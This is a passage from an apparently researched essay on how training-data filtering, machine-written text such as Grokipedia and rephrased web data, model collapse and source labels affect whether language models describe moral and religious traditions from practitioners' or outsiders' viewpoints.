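The 5% and 40% are made up, but Wettig and colleagues' results suggest roughly what real filters might do. If devotional pages survived at the rate of personal blogs and encyclopedic pages at the rate of knowledge articles, practitioners' share would fall from 70% to 28% under FineWeb-Edu's filter and to 58% under DCLM's, so much depends on which filter a developer picks. These survival rates cover blogs and articles on every subject. Both filters keep religion at above-average rates, so religious blogs may survive more often than blogs in general, and the true fall could be smaller.

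### What developers gain

Developers filter because models trained on filtered text do better on tests. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on 350 billion tokens each, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects (37% against 33%), and on ARC, a set of school science questions (57% against 46%). In Wettig and colleagues' smaller experiments, the average score over nine tests was 51.6% without a quality filter, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter and 55.1% with DCLM's.

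Filtering also removes text that nobody would miss. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the web consists of privacy notices, pornography, stray computer code and hate speech, and they see no way to build a collection without selecting. FineWeb-Edu's filter cut the share of spam by more than three-quarters. Some of the removed text presumably uses a religion's name only to sell something or to insult its followers, and removing it would benefit practitioners. A model trained on encyclopedia text may also interpret believers' writing better, since a preacher who mentions Abu Hanifa seldom explains who he was.

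The gains partly reflect the choice of tests, since a filter that selects material for schools should help with school questions. FineWeb-Edu's filter lowered the score from 57.5% to 56.0% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and from 49.9% to 47.9% on Social IQa, which covers how people would feel or react in ordinary situations. Both differences are small, and DCLM's filter raised both scores. But the models trained on filtered text were worse at predicting ordinary web pages, with perplexity rising from 12.1 to 14.7 under FineWeb-Edu's filter and to 14.0 under DCLM's. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "data quality" depends on which tests a developer cares about. Their nine tests don't cover questions like what a son owes his mother.

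A developer can also set how much text to take from each topic and format, then use a filter to pick the best pages within each group. When Wettig and colleagues did this, the average test score rose to about 56% with either filter, higher than with filtering alone. The same method would let a developer compare sermons with other sermons instead of with encyclopedia entries. In the invented example, keeping the best 15.5% of the devotional pages and the best 15.5% of the encyclopedic ones would leave practitioners' share at 70%. However, Wettig and colleagues chose their proportions to improve test scores, so their results don't show how scores would change if a developer chose the proportions for practitioners' sake.

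### The missing count for other traditions

These studies come close to measuring how well pages survive filtering in only one group of practitioners, which is English-speaking and largely Christian. Its pages survived well. The studies include no comparable measurement for Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish or Sikh sites, or for any site that teaches Confucian or Yoruba ethics. The rise in religion's share under the newer filters could also be mostly Christian. Penedo and colleagues report that "christian" is among the words that FineWeb over-represents, so a filter could favour church pages, remove many mosque pages, and still raise religion's share.

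The missing measurement would take fairly little work. Wettig and colleagues have released their sample with its topic and format labels, and the filters are public. A researcher could take pages from Religion and from Literature, where the scheme puts philosophy, and ask readers who know each tradition to mark which tradition a page concerns and whether its author writes from inside it. The researcher would then compare how many pages of each kind survive each filter. A few dozen pages of each kind would be enough to detect a gap as wide as survival rates of 5% and 40%, but a gap as small as 10% and 14% would require about a thousand of each.

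To include advice like the aunt's, the researcher would also have to search the text on social life for people who are passing on a moral tradition without saying so. Most of that text has no connection with any moral tradition.

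## Machine-written text on moral traditions and its return as training data

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used language models to write a growing share of web pages, and developers now have models rewrite other pages before training on them. A model that learned about a tradition mainly from outsiders will probably describe it as they do, and a later model may then train on that description. Machine-translated text has entered small Wikipedias, a language model writes all of the encyclopedia Grokipedia, and Nvidia has released 1.9 trillion tokens of text that models produced from web pages. No study appears to have measured how much this changes the share of text about a moral tradition that its practitioners write, so the evidence is indirect.

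### How the Greenlandic Wikipedia filled up

Greenlandic, an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, had its own Wikipedia for about two decades. Only one or two Greenlandic users contributed in that time, according to the closing statement in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers coordinate Wikipedia's language editions. Other people pasted in machine-translated articles, using experimental programs for Greenlandic at first and later AI tools such as Google Translate, which added the language in 2024.

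Kenneth Wehr, a German with academic training in Greenlandic, was the only active administrator of Greenlandic Wikipedia. Jacob Judah reported in MIT Technology Review in September 2025 that Wehr had started the job four years earlier by deleting nearly everything on the site. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Greenlandic can express in one long word what takes a sentence in English, and translation programs had little text to learn how such words work from. The programs often produced nonsense, and volunteers who couldn't read Greenlandic couldn't tell.

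Bad articles can also make later translation programs worse, because a developer who needs training text in a small language will almost certainly use its Wikipedia. A program that learns invented words there will produce more of them, and volunteers may paste those into new articles.

In September 2025 Wikipedia's Language Committee agreed to close the edition and move what was left to the Incubator, a site for trial editions. It cited the lack of a community, the risk of harm to the language and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland. The closure doesn't affect copies that developers had already downloaded.

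The committee was protecting a language and did not discuss ethics in its statement. But a better translation program would have created a different problem for anyone who wanted to learn Greenlandic ethics from the site. If a volunteer translated English Wikipedia's article on generosity into faultless Greenlandic, it would still be an English-language account in Greenlandic words, much as the 1908 Setswana Bible put a missionary's view of the ancestors into Setswana. Wehr could spot nonsense at a glance, but a fluent second-hand account would have been much harder for him to find, and he would have had less reason to delete it.

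### Yoruba, Cebuano and other editions

Greenlandic was an extreme case, but volunteers on four African-language editions told Judah that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. He estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages in Inuktitut, a relative of Greenlandic spoken in Canada, contained machine-translated passages.

Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, examined every Wikipedia edition except English with the methods that developers use to clean ordinary web text. They deleted characters from the wrong alphabet, then exact copies of articles, then near-identical articles. This removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the text, because most of the deleted articles were very short. In Cebuano, a language of the Philippines in which bots wrote most of Wikipedia, deleting near-identical articles alone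 removed 80% of 6.1 million articles. Such bots fill in templates and are much older than ChatGPT.

Removing exact copies eliminated almost 60% of the Yoruba edition's 33,819 articles. Many of those removed consisted of a single word, *Ìtokasí* ("Reference"). An earlier study that Tatariya and colleagues cite found that non-native speakers had apparently written much of the Yoruba and Twi Wikipedias, without the accents that readers need. The Yoruba edition's size is therefore a poor measure of how many Yoruba speakers write for it.

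A fluent translation can misdescribe people's ethics in a way an empty article can't, but these methods don't detect translations when both the translation and its source use the Latin alphabet. The researchers say that finding translated text without human readers is difficult, especially in small languages. They put 113 editions in the least-resourced languages, about a third of all Wikipedias, in their top quality tier, which they take as a sign of dedicated moderators. A small edition can therefore stay clean if someone maintains it. Models trained on the cleaned text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on all the text, so a developer loses little by discarding the rest.

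### What Grokipedia took from Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considered biased. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the citations, and readers can only suggest corrections.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of the 885,279 articles available when Grokipedia launched. Of these, 56% carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. To compare the two encyclopedias, the researchers split each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and used a program to measure how closely the passages matched in content. Articles with the notice had an average similarity to Wikipedia's of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also copies. For example, the entry on a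 power station in West Bengal repeated Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

Grokipedia favoured subjects that people already read about on Wikipedia. At launch it had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects drew 69% of that site's page views. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, estimated that a Wikipedia page with few views had a 0.5% chance of inclusion and one with very many views an 83% chance, other things being equal. An article on Confucianism was therefore much more likely to have a machine-written version than one on *omoluabi*. Grok was more likely to rewrite pages that had many references or recent disputes between editors. In the political and conspiracy-related articles that Hadad and colleagues studied, it mostly kept the same actors and relations between them but changed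 the tone.

A developer who trains on both sites might count Wikipedia's account of a tradition twice. Duplicate removal would catch verbatim copies but not the articles Grok has paraphrased. The writers Said criticised restated one another's claims over generations, but a model can paraphrase hundreds of thousands of articles in a few weeks.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found that Grokipedia's articles on 1,394 politicians shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the second, and they warn that earlier findings may not hold to the same extent. Grok also appears to have rewritten part of the encyclopedia in March 2026.

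### Grokipedia's sources on religion and philosophy

Grokipedia doesn't follow Wikipedia's sourcing rules, so in principle it could cite the elder's grandson. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compared 1,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. Its current version uses articles collected in September 2026. User-generated content, such as personal blogs, forum comments and social media posts, made up 4.9 times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia. In the group of articles that includes philosophy and religion, academic works supplied 14% of the citations in the average Wikipedia article and under 5% in the average Grokipedia article.

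Practitioners do write blogs and forum posts, so this shift might bring in more of them, but it might equally bring in their critics or people with no connection to the tradition. Mehdizadeh and colleagues record the type of each cited source but not who wrote it, and they group religion with biographies, entertainment and sport. Triedman and Mantzarlis had earlier found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's, which seems to contradict the later result. The difference is partly due to the counting method. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, whereas the later study classified individual works and so counted a scholarly book on Google Books as academic. Triedman and Mantzarlis also used Grokipedia's launch version and a much larger set of articles.

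*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares the political leanings of the news sources cited in the two encyclopedias. The final version covers nearly 18,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia pages, according to Trinity College Dublin. About a third of the Grokipedia articles stayed close to Wikipedia's. In its rewritten articles on religion, history and literature, Grokipedia cited news outlets further to the right than Wikipedia did. In an article on Islam, this would replace some outsiders' descriptions with those of other outsiders.

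None of these studies compares the two encyclopedias' entries on a single moral tradition. The nearest case is the novelist Ayn Rand, who taught an ethics of rational self-interest and still has an organised following. Among the eight article pairs whose sources differed most, hers is the only one that Mehdizadeh and colleagues file under philosophy and religion. On a scale where 1 means the same proportions of each type of source, the two articles about her scored 0.16, against a median of 0.89 for all pairs. The score doesn't show which article is closer to how her admirers understand her. Someone would have to read both and follow the footnotes to find out, as with the three books on *omoluabi*.

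A finding about politicians suggests that Grok may not always write like an outsider. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a program to classify whether each sentence in the biographies of American politicians seemed to come from an author who supports conservatives or liberals. The more conservative the politician was, the more conservative the author seemed, and this trend was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. One explanation they offer is that Grok writes about each politician as a supporter would. If Grok did this with religions, its article on Sikh ethics would sound more like a Sikh than Wikipedia's does, even if no Sikh was involved in writing it. Their program can't fully distinguish taking a side from describing one, and nobody has tried the test on religion.

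### Corrections that nobody reviews

Grokipedia's text can reach people who never visit the site, because a chatbot that searches the web before answering can use text from a page it finds without being trained on it. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, tests by the *Guardian* found that the model cited Grokipedia on some specific but controversial topics, including Iran and the Holocaust. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that the analytics firm Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, compared with an estimated 25 million for Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

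Anyone who finds a mistake about their own tradition on Grokipedia has had little chance of correcting it. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026), by Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson in Lawfare, reports that the site stopped reviewing suggested edits around 24 April 2026. More than 13,000 suggestions were left waiting, and the site resolved none of them in the following three months. A mass rewrite on 14 March had already cut the links between suggestions and the sentences they referred to, and some accepted edits then appeared as rejected.

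Grokipedia, the machine-written encyclopedia, may also have led people to return to Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies in which pages with a Grokipedia counterpart afterwards received more views and more human edits. The increase in editing was larger where the two versions differed more.

Whether developers train on Grokipedia is not publicly known. No technical barrier would stop them, since Triedman and Mantzarlis have put their copy of it online for researchers, and many quality filters select for long, orderly, factual-sounding articles.

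### Rewriting web pages for training

Some developers produce machine-written training text on purpose. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University took passages from C4, the filtered web snapshot in the *Washington Post*'s ranking, and had a small open model, Mistral 7B, rewrite them. They wrote four prompts, each for a different style: very simple sentences that a toddler could follow, high-quality English like that of Wikipedia, terse and learned prose with rare words, and a conversation of questions and answers. They kept the passages to about 300 tokens because the model tended to drop information from longer ones.

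Maini and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. On C4, the models learned about three times as fast as on the originals alone. With the same amount of computing, accuracy rose by about two percentage points on average over 13 question-answering tests. The gain makes sense, since the rewritten text repeats the content of a messy page in clean sentences and a form close to the test questions. They kept the originals in the mixture partly so that the models would understand the messy text users type.

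Nvidia applied the method on a much larger scale in Nemotron-CC. Of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens, 4.4 trillion are original web text and 1.9 trillion are text that models produced from it. Nvidia used the Wikipedia-style prompt on pages it had rated low in quality, to remove errors and clutter while keeping the useful content. It used the same prompt on high-rated pages and also had models turn them into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. The Wikipedia-style rewrites come to about 700 billion tokens, more than 200 times the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia in GPT-3's training data.

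A model trained on the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, than the same model trained on DCLM's data. Nvidia had also changed how it selected pages, so rewriting doesn't account for the whole gain. Other developers have also found rewriting useful. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, rephrased factual text for its Kimi K2 model in 2025, and Nvidia's second version of the dataset, also from 2025, includes question-and-answer pairs that models wrote in English and then translated into 15 languages. Feiyang Kang and colleagues tested many mixtures of training data for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural web text, but training on a mixture with about one-third rewritten text could be five to ten times as fast.

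### A Friday sermon in the style of Wikipedia

Suppose a mosque in Bradford posts the text of its Friday sermon, and part of it reads: "Brothers, one of you still owes the man who painted his kitchen. The Prophet, peace be upon him, told us to pay the worker before his sweat dries, and this man's sweat has been dry since the winter. I can see you looking at your shoes. Don't shake my hand at the door today. Ring him first."

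A model asked to put this into Wikipedia-style English might write: "Islamic ethics emphasises the prompt payment of workers. A hadith attributed to Muhammad instructs employers to pay a labourer before his sweat dries. Muslim preachers often cite this saying to encourage believers to settle their debts."

Both passages are invented. The second is accurate and in one way more useful, because readers who don't know the saying can learn from it that the saying is a hadith and who the Prophet is. But "attributed to" introduces a doubt that the imam doesn't have, and the last sentence generalizes from one sermon to preachers in general, with no evidence from the page. The rewritten version also omits the debtor, the painter and the handshake. The imam was using his standing in the congregation to get a bill paid that afternoon, and readers would not learn from the rewrite that imams do this.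 The rewrite replaces "told us" with "Muslim preachers", so by Smith's pronoun test the text would now count as written from outside the community.

This passage would be hard to classify for anyone later counting practitioners' tokens, because the content comes from an imam but the stance is an outsider's, and the rewritten text omits the mosque's name. A real model might keep more of the original, since the prompt asks for a paraphrase and doesn't mention the third person. The question-and-answer prompt might also preserve the "you". Nobody seems to have checked what happens to sermons.

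Nvidia's release includes both the original low-scoring pages and the rewrites, so developers can still use the imam's own words. Many won't want to, because they would be adding pages that Nvidia rated lowest. The method also doesn't require an encyclopedic style. A developer could ask a model to rewrite an encyclopedia entry as advice to a nephew, but the model would have to make up the person being advised.

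### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a passage that had started with medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

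The researchers distinguish an early stage of collapse, in which models lose the rare cases, from a late stage, in which the output has little in common with the original text. Most of the loss at the early stage is a matter of sampling. Suppose that one page in 1,000 about Muslims and mortgages gives Ayatollah al-Sistani's answer, and that a model writes new pages that repeat each answer in exactly the right proportion. If an answer has probability q and the model writes M pages, the chance that none of them contains it is

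(1 − q)^M.

With q = 0.001 and M = 1,000, this chance is about 37%. A model trained only on those pages would never have seen the answer, so it could not bring it back. With 10,000 pages the chance falls to about 0.005%, but the risk recurs with the next generation. Real models probably lose rare answers faster than this, because developers train assistants to prefer likely ones.

The experiment threw away nearly everything that people had written. In a second version the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation, and the models deteriorated much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and argued that on the real web new text joins the old text without replacing it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they worked out both cases. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error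 after n generations is n times the error c of the first model. If the data accumulates, generation i adds only about c/i² to the error, so the total never exceeds

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = c × π²/6,

or about 1.64 times the original error, however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models and with image generators gave the same pattern.

The reply seems right about dramatic collapse, since nobody is deleting the old web. But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed for simplified models that even a small fixed share of machine-written text can stop a model from improving as its training data grows, so accumulation doesn't prevent every harm. The reply also doesn't settle the question for moral traditions, because it concerns a model's average error over all its text, and practitioners write so little of that text that their share could halve with hardly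 any effect on the average.

### Practitioners' share when machine text accumulates

Practitioners' share of the text about a tradition can fall as machine-written text accumulates. As an invented example, suppose the web holds 100 million tokens about a tradition, practitioners wrote 40% of them, and the total grows by a quarter each year. People write half of the new text, and practitioners' share of that half is still 40%. Models write the other half, and practitioners publish only 10% of it, such as sermons that an imam drafts with a chatbot and then corrects. Practitioners' share of the new text is therefore 25%, the average of 40% and 10%.

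After one year the stock is 125 million tokens. Practitioners have their original 40 million and 25% of the new 25 million, which makes 46.25 million, or 37%. In general, if s is the share in one year, the share in the next is

s′ = (s + 0.25 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.8s + 0.05,

and after t years it is 25% + 15% × 0.8^t. This gives 30% after five years. The share tends towards 25%, the share in the new text, and never falls below it.

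Practitioners lose none of their text in this example. After five years they have about 91 million tokens, more than twice what they started with, but the total has grown to 305 million. A model that could identify their writing would have more of it to learn from than before.

The result depends on what the new text follows. In the example, people keep writing as they always did, and the models' output has a fixed share. It may be more realistic for practitioners' share of the machine-written text to depend on what the models have read, so that it stays at a quarter of their share in the current stock. It is also possible that people come to learn the tradition from the same stock, in which case practitioners' share of new human text would fall with the stock as well. The first year is the same each time:

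| Assumption | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares stay fixed (40% and 10%) | 37% | 30% | 27% | 25% |
| The share of machine text follows the stock | 37% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| The shares of machine and human text both follow the stock | 37% | 27% | 18% | 0% |

Practitioners' share settles well above zero, even if models copy models, as long as people write from a source other than the web, such as their families and congregations. It disappears only if human writers also depend on the web. That seems unlikely for Islam, which has mosques around the world. A young Navajo far from the reservation who learns about *k'e* from a chatbot and then writes a blog post about it would be closer to the last row of the table.

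The example's inputs are all guesses. The 10% is the most doubtful because it is the only one nobody has tried to estimate. If practitioners adopted chatbots more eagerly than outsiders did, their share of the machine-written text could exceed 40%, and the total share would rise. Even then, a sermon that a chatbot writes for an imam might not sound like the imam.

### How much of the web models write

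The assumption that models write half of the new text is close to one published estimate. In October 2025 the marketing firm Graphite reported on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, published between 2020 and May 2025. A detection program classed about half of the most recent ones as mainly AI-written, a share that had been roughly stable for a year. The program also flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, so it makes some mistakes. Ahrefs examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025 and found AI-written text on 74% of them, but judged only 2.5% to be entirely AI-written. The two firms measured different things, and both sell services to web publishers.

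Most of this is probably advertising and product advice. Graphite also found that articles by people made up most of Google's search results, and developers' filters may remove much of the rest. Neither firm gives a figure for pages on religion or ethics.

Wikipedia has had less machine-written text. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff found in 2024 that detection programs set to flag only 1% of older articles flagged about 5% of new English articles from that August. In August 2025 English Wikipedia began allowing editors to nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. In March 2026 it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use a model to correct the language of their own writing, and machine translation to bring in articles from other Wikipedias.

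The exception for translation could help practitioners reach English readers. Yoruba speakers could write an article for Yoruba Wikipedia and have it translated, if its sources met English Wikipedia's rules. But AI translation also introduces mistakes. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how paid contributors used AI to translate existing articles into other languages. Some translations swapped one source for another or added unsourced sentences, and others added paragraphs that cited unrelated sources. In response, editors restricted some of those contributors.

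English Wikipedia's ban applies only to that edition, because each language edition makes its own rules. Small editions are where volunteers are most likely to paste in a translation they can't read, and where developers have the least other text to use. An edition with only one active administrator could adopt the same ban, but that person would have to enforce it alone.

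## Source labels and tracing: why a question draws an encyclopedic answer

The wording of a question also affects whose account of a tradition a model gives. A model learns to predict what usually follows a piece of text. Most people who ask "What does this tradition teach about lying?" are outsiders, and most pages that answer the question explain the tradition to them. A model could therefore answer like an encyclopedia even if practitioners wrote most of its training text on the subject. Experiments with labelled training text support this explanation, but the later training that turns a model into an assistant could also produce the same encyclopedic style.

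### What an opening reveals about the writer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trains on 10,000 documents about one tradition, 7,000 written by practitioners and 3,000 by outsiders. People who live by a tradition seldom need to ask the question about lying, so it opens only 1 in every 1,000 of the practitioners' documents, compared with 20 in every 1,000 of the outsiders'. That makes 7 documents by practitioners and 60 by outsiders. Someone who had seen only the question could be about 90% sure (60 out of 67) that an outsider wrote the rest.

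Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(outsider | opening) = (0.020 × 0.3) / (0.020 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 0.7) ≈ 0.90.

Nobody programs this calculation into a model. But the loss in pretraining is lowest when the model's predictions match how often each continuation really occurs, so training pushes the model towards a weighted mixture of the two kinds of text:

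P(next word) = 0.90 × P(next word | outsider) + 0.10 × P(next word | practitioner).

The first few words of the answer make an encyclopedic continuation even more likely. Once the model has written "Adherents traditionally regard honesty as", it continues from those words, and very few documents by practitioners contain them.

A different opening can have the opposite effect. Suppose that a line like "I told my mother I'd paid the rent, and she has found out" opens 10 in every 1,000 of the practitioners' documents and 1 in every 1,000 of the outsiders'. Then it opens 70 documents by practitioners and 3 by outsiders. The table shows how the chance that an outsider wrote the matching text changes with practitioners' share of the documents. The lowest share in the table is their share of the pages left after the invented filter was applied to 10,000 pages.

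| Practitioners' share of documents | Question about the tradition's teaching | Confession about the rent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 0.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 4% |
| 23% | 99% | 26% |

With these figures, if a developer raised practitioners' share from 70% to 95%, outsiders would still have written about half of the text that matches the first question. A user would change the answer's voice more by describing the quarrel over the rent.

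The result depends heavily on the two rates, which must differ between traditions. Muslim jurists publish answers under questions much like the one about lying, and Christian catechisms have used questions and answers for centuries. If practitioners used the opening in 10 of every 1,000 documents, the outsiders' chance would fall from 90% to 46%. The effect should therefore be weaker for Islam than for Yoruba ethics, whose practitioners have published little in this form.

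### Web addresses in front of the text

If a model can infer the kind of source from an opening, an explicit label should make this easier. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out of the loss, so the model learned to use them but not to produce them. For the last 10%, they trained on text without domains so the model would also work without a label.

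A model trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM's filtered web text, with web addresses included, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Without the addresses, the same model averaged 55.7% and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

The researchers then put a web address in front of the test questions. The labelled model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The model had learned the same facts in all three cases, so the address changed how well it used them.

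In another test, Gao and colleagues had the models write 4,096 passages and scored them with a program that detects toxic language. Typing Wikipedia's address first made both models' passages less toxic, though the effect was larger for the model trained with labels than for the ordinary model, which had trained without them. Neither model had received assistant training, so a model can pick up a source's manner from web text alone. But made-up addresses raised the ordinary model's average on the ten knowledge tests by only 0.1 points.

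Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string, and the labelled model did just as well on the tests, so the labels evidently helped by grouping documents from the same source. A developer who wanted a model to keep a mosque's sermons apart from news reports about mosques could label each source with any consistent code. Labelling only the largest 0.2% of domains, which supplied 42% of the text, helped less than labelling all of them, so labels on small sites seem to matter too.

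The experiments covered only English, with one training run per setting, and measured test scores and toxicity. They did not test whether a model given a temple's web address would write as "we". A domain is also only a rough guide to the writer, since a newspaper's domain covers both a believer's column and a reporter's story about the believer's church.

Labels may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on text from artificial grammars, where the researchers knew exactly which kind of text each document was. It reported that training with labels made a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short opening. If this also holds for real web pages, a user who typed two unlabeled lines in the manner of the Confucian aunt might be less likely to get a reply in the same manner.

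### English sources for other countries' subjects

Most people don't type web addresses. They ask for information, and Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied what models claim when they do. They gave 27 models 200 kinds of request, such as "write me an essay about", on 155 topics. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same. The researchers measured variety with

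D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. A model that makes four claims equally often has D = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of its claims and the others for 1% each, D is about 1.2.

In most model families, newer models made more varied claims than older ones, which is evidence against a steady loss of variety. All of them still had less variety than ordinary web search. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, compared with at least 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on each topic.

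For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also matched the models' claims about national subjects to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models represented the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. All the requests were in English, so this fits the explanation that the opening of a text affects which sources a model draws on. But the researchers had chosen topics with reasonably full English articles, and longer articles contain more claims to match, which could account for some of the gap.

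The study contains little directly about moral traditions. Its national subjects are mostly people and events, such as Nelson Mandela and the French Revolution. Qingming, the festival when Chinese families tend their ancestors' graves, is among the subjects closest to ethics. A model that closely followed Chinese Wikipedia's article on Qingming would still not sound like a family at a graveside. The researchers also left out requests for creative writing, such as songs, and kept requests for information, which are the most likely to draw an encyclopedic answer.

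### Pretraining or assistant training

All 27 models had been through assistant training, which could explain a neutral voice even without any influence from web text. A company has good reasons not to let an assistant say "we Muslims" to a Hindu customer. It can write example answers in a balanced third person, and the people who rate answers may prefer them. If this explanation is right, a model would answer the question about lying in the style of an encyclopedia even if its training data contained few encyclopedias.

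Researchers can separate the two causes by varying one stage of training while keeping the other fixed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The study trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's sets of instructions and answers. The biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the finetuning data.

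*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked bias through successive stages of training and found that the later stages played a larger role. The bias it calls deep stayed close to its pretrained level, while the bias it calls shallow first appeared in large amounts when models were trained on example answers, and kept growing. Total bias rose from 35.8% after that stage to 46.2% after training on preferences between answers, and to 51.5% after a final round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks with checkable results.

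Assistant training can pass on what a model learned in pretraining. Developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human raters, and they usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on identical preference data but built from different pretrained models, Llama and Gemma. They still differed in how they weighed words about freedom and success against words about love and family. Even if raters had judged answers about a son's duty to his mother identically, the two reward models might have scored those answers differently.

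None of these studies measured whether a model sounds like an outsider, but together with the result on Wikipedia's address, they make it unlikely that assistant training is the only source of the neutral voice. Pretraining probably supplies the voice and connects it with questions about what a tradition teaches. Assistant training may then extend it to openings that would otherwise draw something else, such as the confession about the rent.

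This guess is testable because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at each stage of training. A researcher could give the question and the confession to a pretrained OLMo model and to the assistant made from it. If the pretrained model produced an explanation of the tradition after the question but scolding or comfort after the confession, while the assistant produced an explanation after both, the difference would come from assistant training. Measuring the stance of only finished assistants can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of assistant training.

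### Tracing an answer to its documents

The Allen Institute also publishes OLMo's training data, so people can search it for the documents behind an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents used to train the largest OLMo 2 assistant, including the example conversations.

The tool first finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also occur verbatim in the training data. It can do this in seconds because the developers have sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. It then keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, which it estimates by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each run. This favours long runs with rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 runs. For each run, it retrieves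 up to ten documents, chosen at random if more than ten contain it, and ranks them by how much vocabulary they share with the question and the answer.

Suppose an OLMo model explains *ren* by writing "To subdue one's self and return to propriety". The tool might show Project Gutenberg's copy of Legge, an open textbook and a forum post that quotes him. A reader could open all three and see who is speaking. The match would prove that Legge's wording was in the training data, but not which copy the model learned it from or that any single copy made a difference.

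Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence of what caused an answer and does not support the answer's claims. Their relevance checks are another reason for caution. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the first document displayed by the final version at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

A missing match proves even less, because the tool finds only identical wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code after renaming the variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Similarly, if a model learned something from an imam's sermon and restated it in neutral prose, the tool would find no match to the sermon. It might well match the restatement to an encyclopedia that happened to use the same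 phrases, so a count of matches could exaggerate how much the model learned from encyclopedias.

To establish that a document caused an answer, researchers would have to show that the answer changes when they remove the document from training. *TRAK* (2023), which describes a method for estimating such effects, defines fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Yet the benchmark it uses checks whether a method finds texts that express the fact, which is easier to verify. Liu and colleagues say that established methods for estimating influence require too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

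### The EU's training summaries

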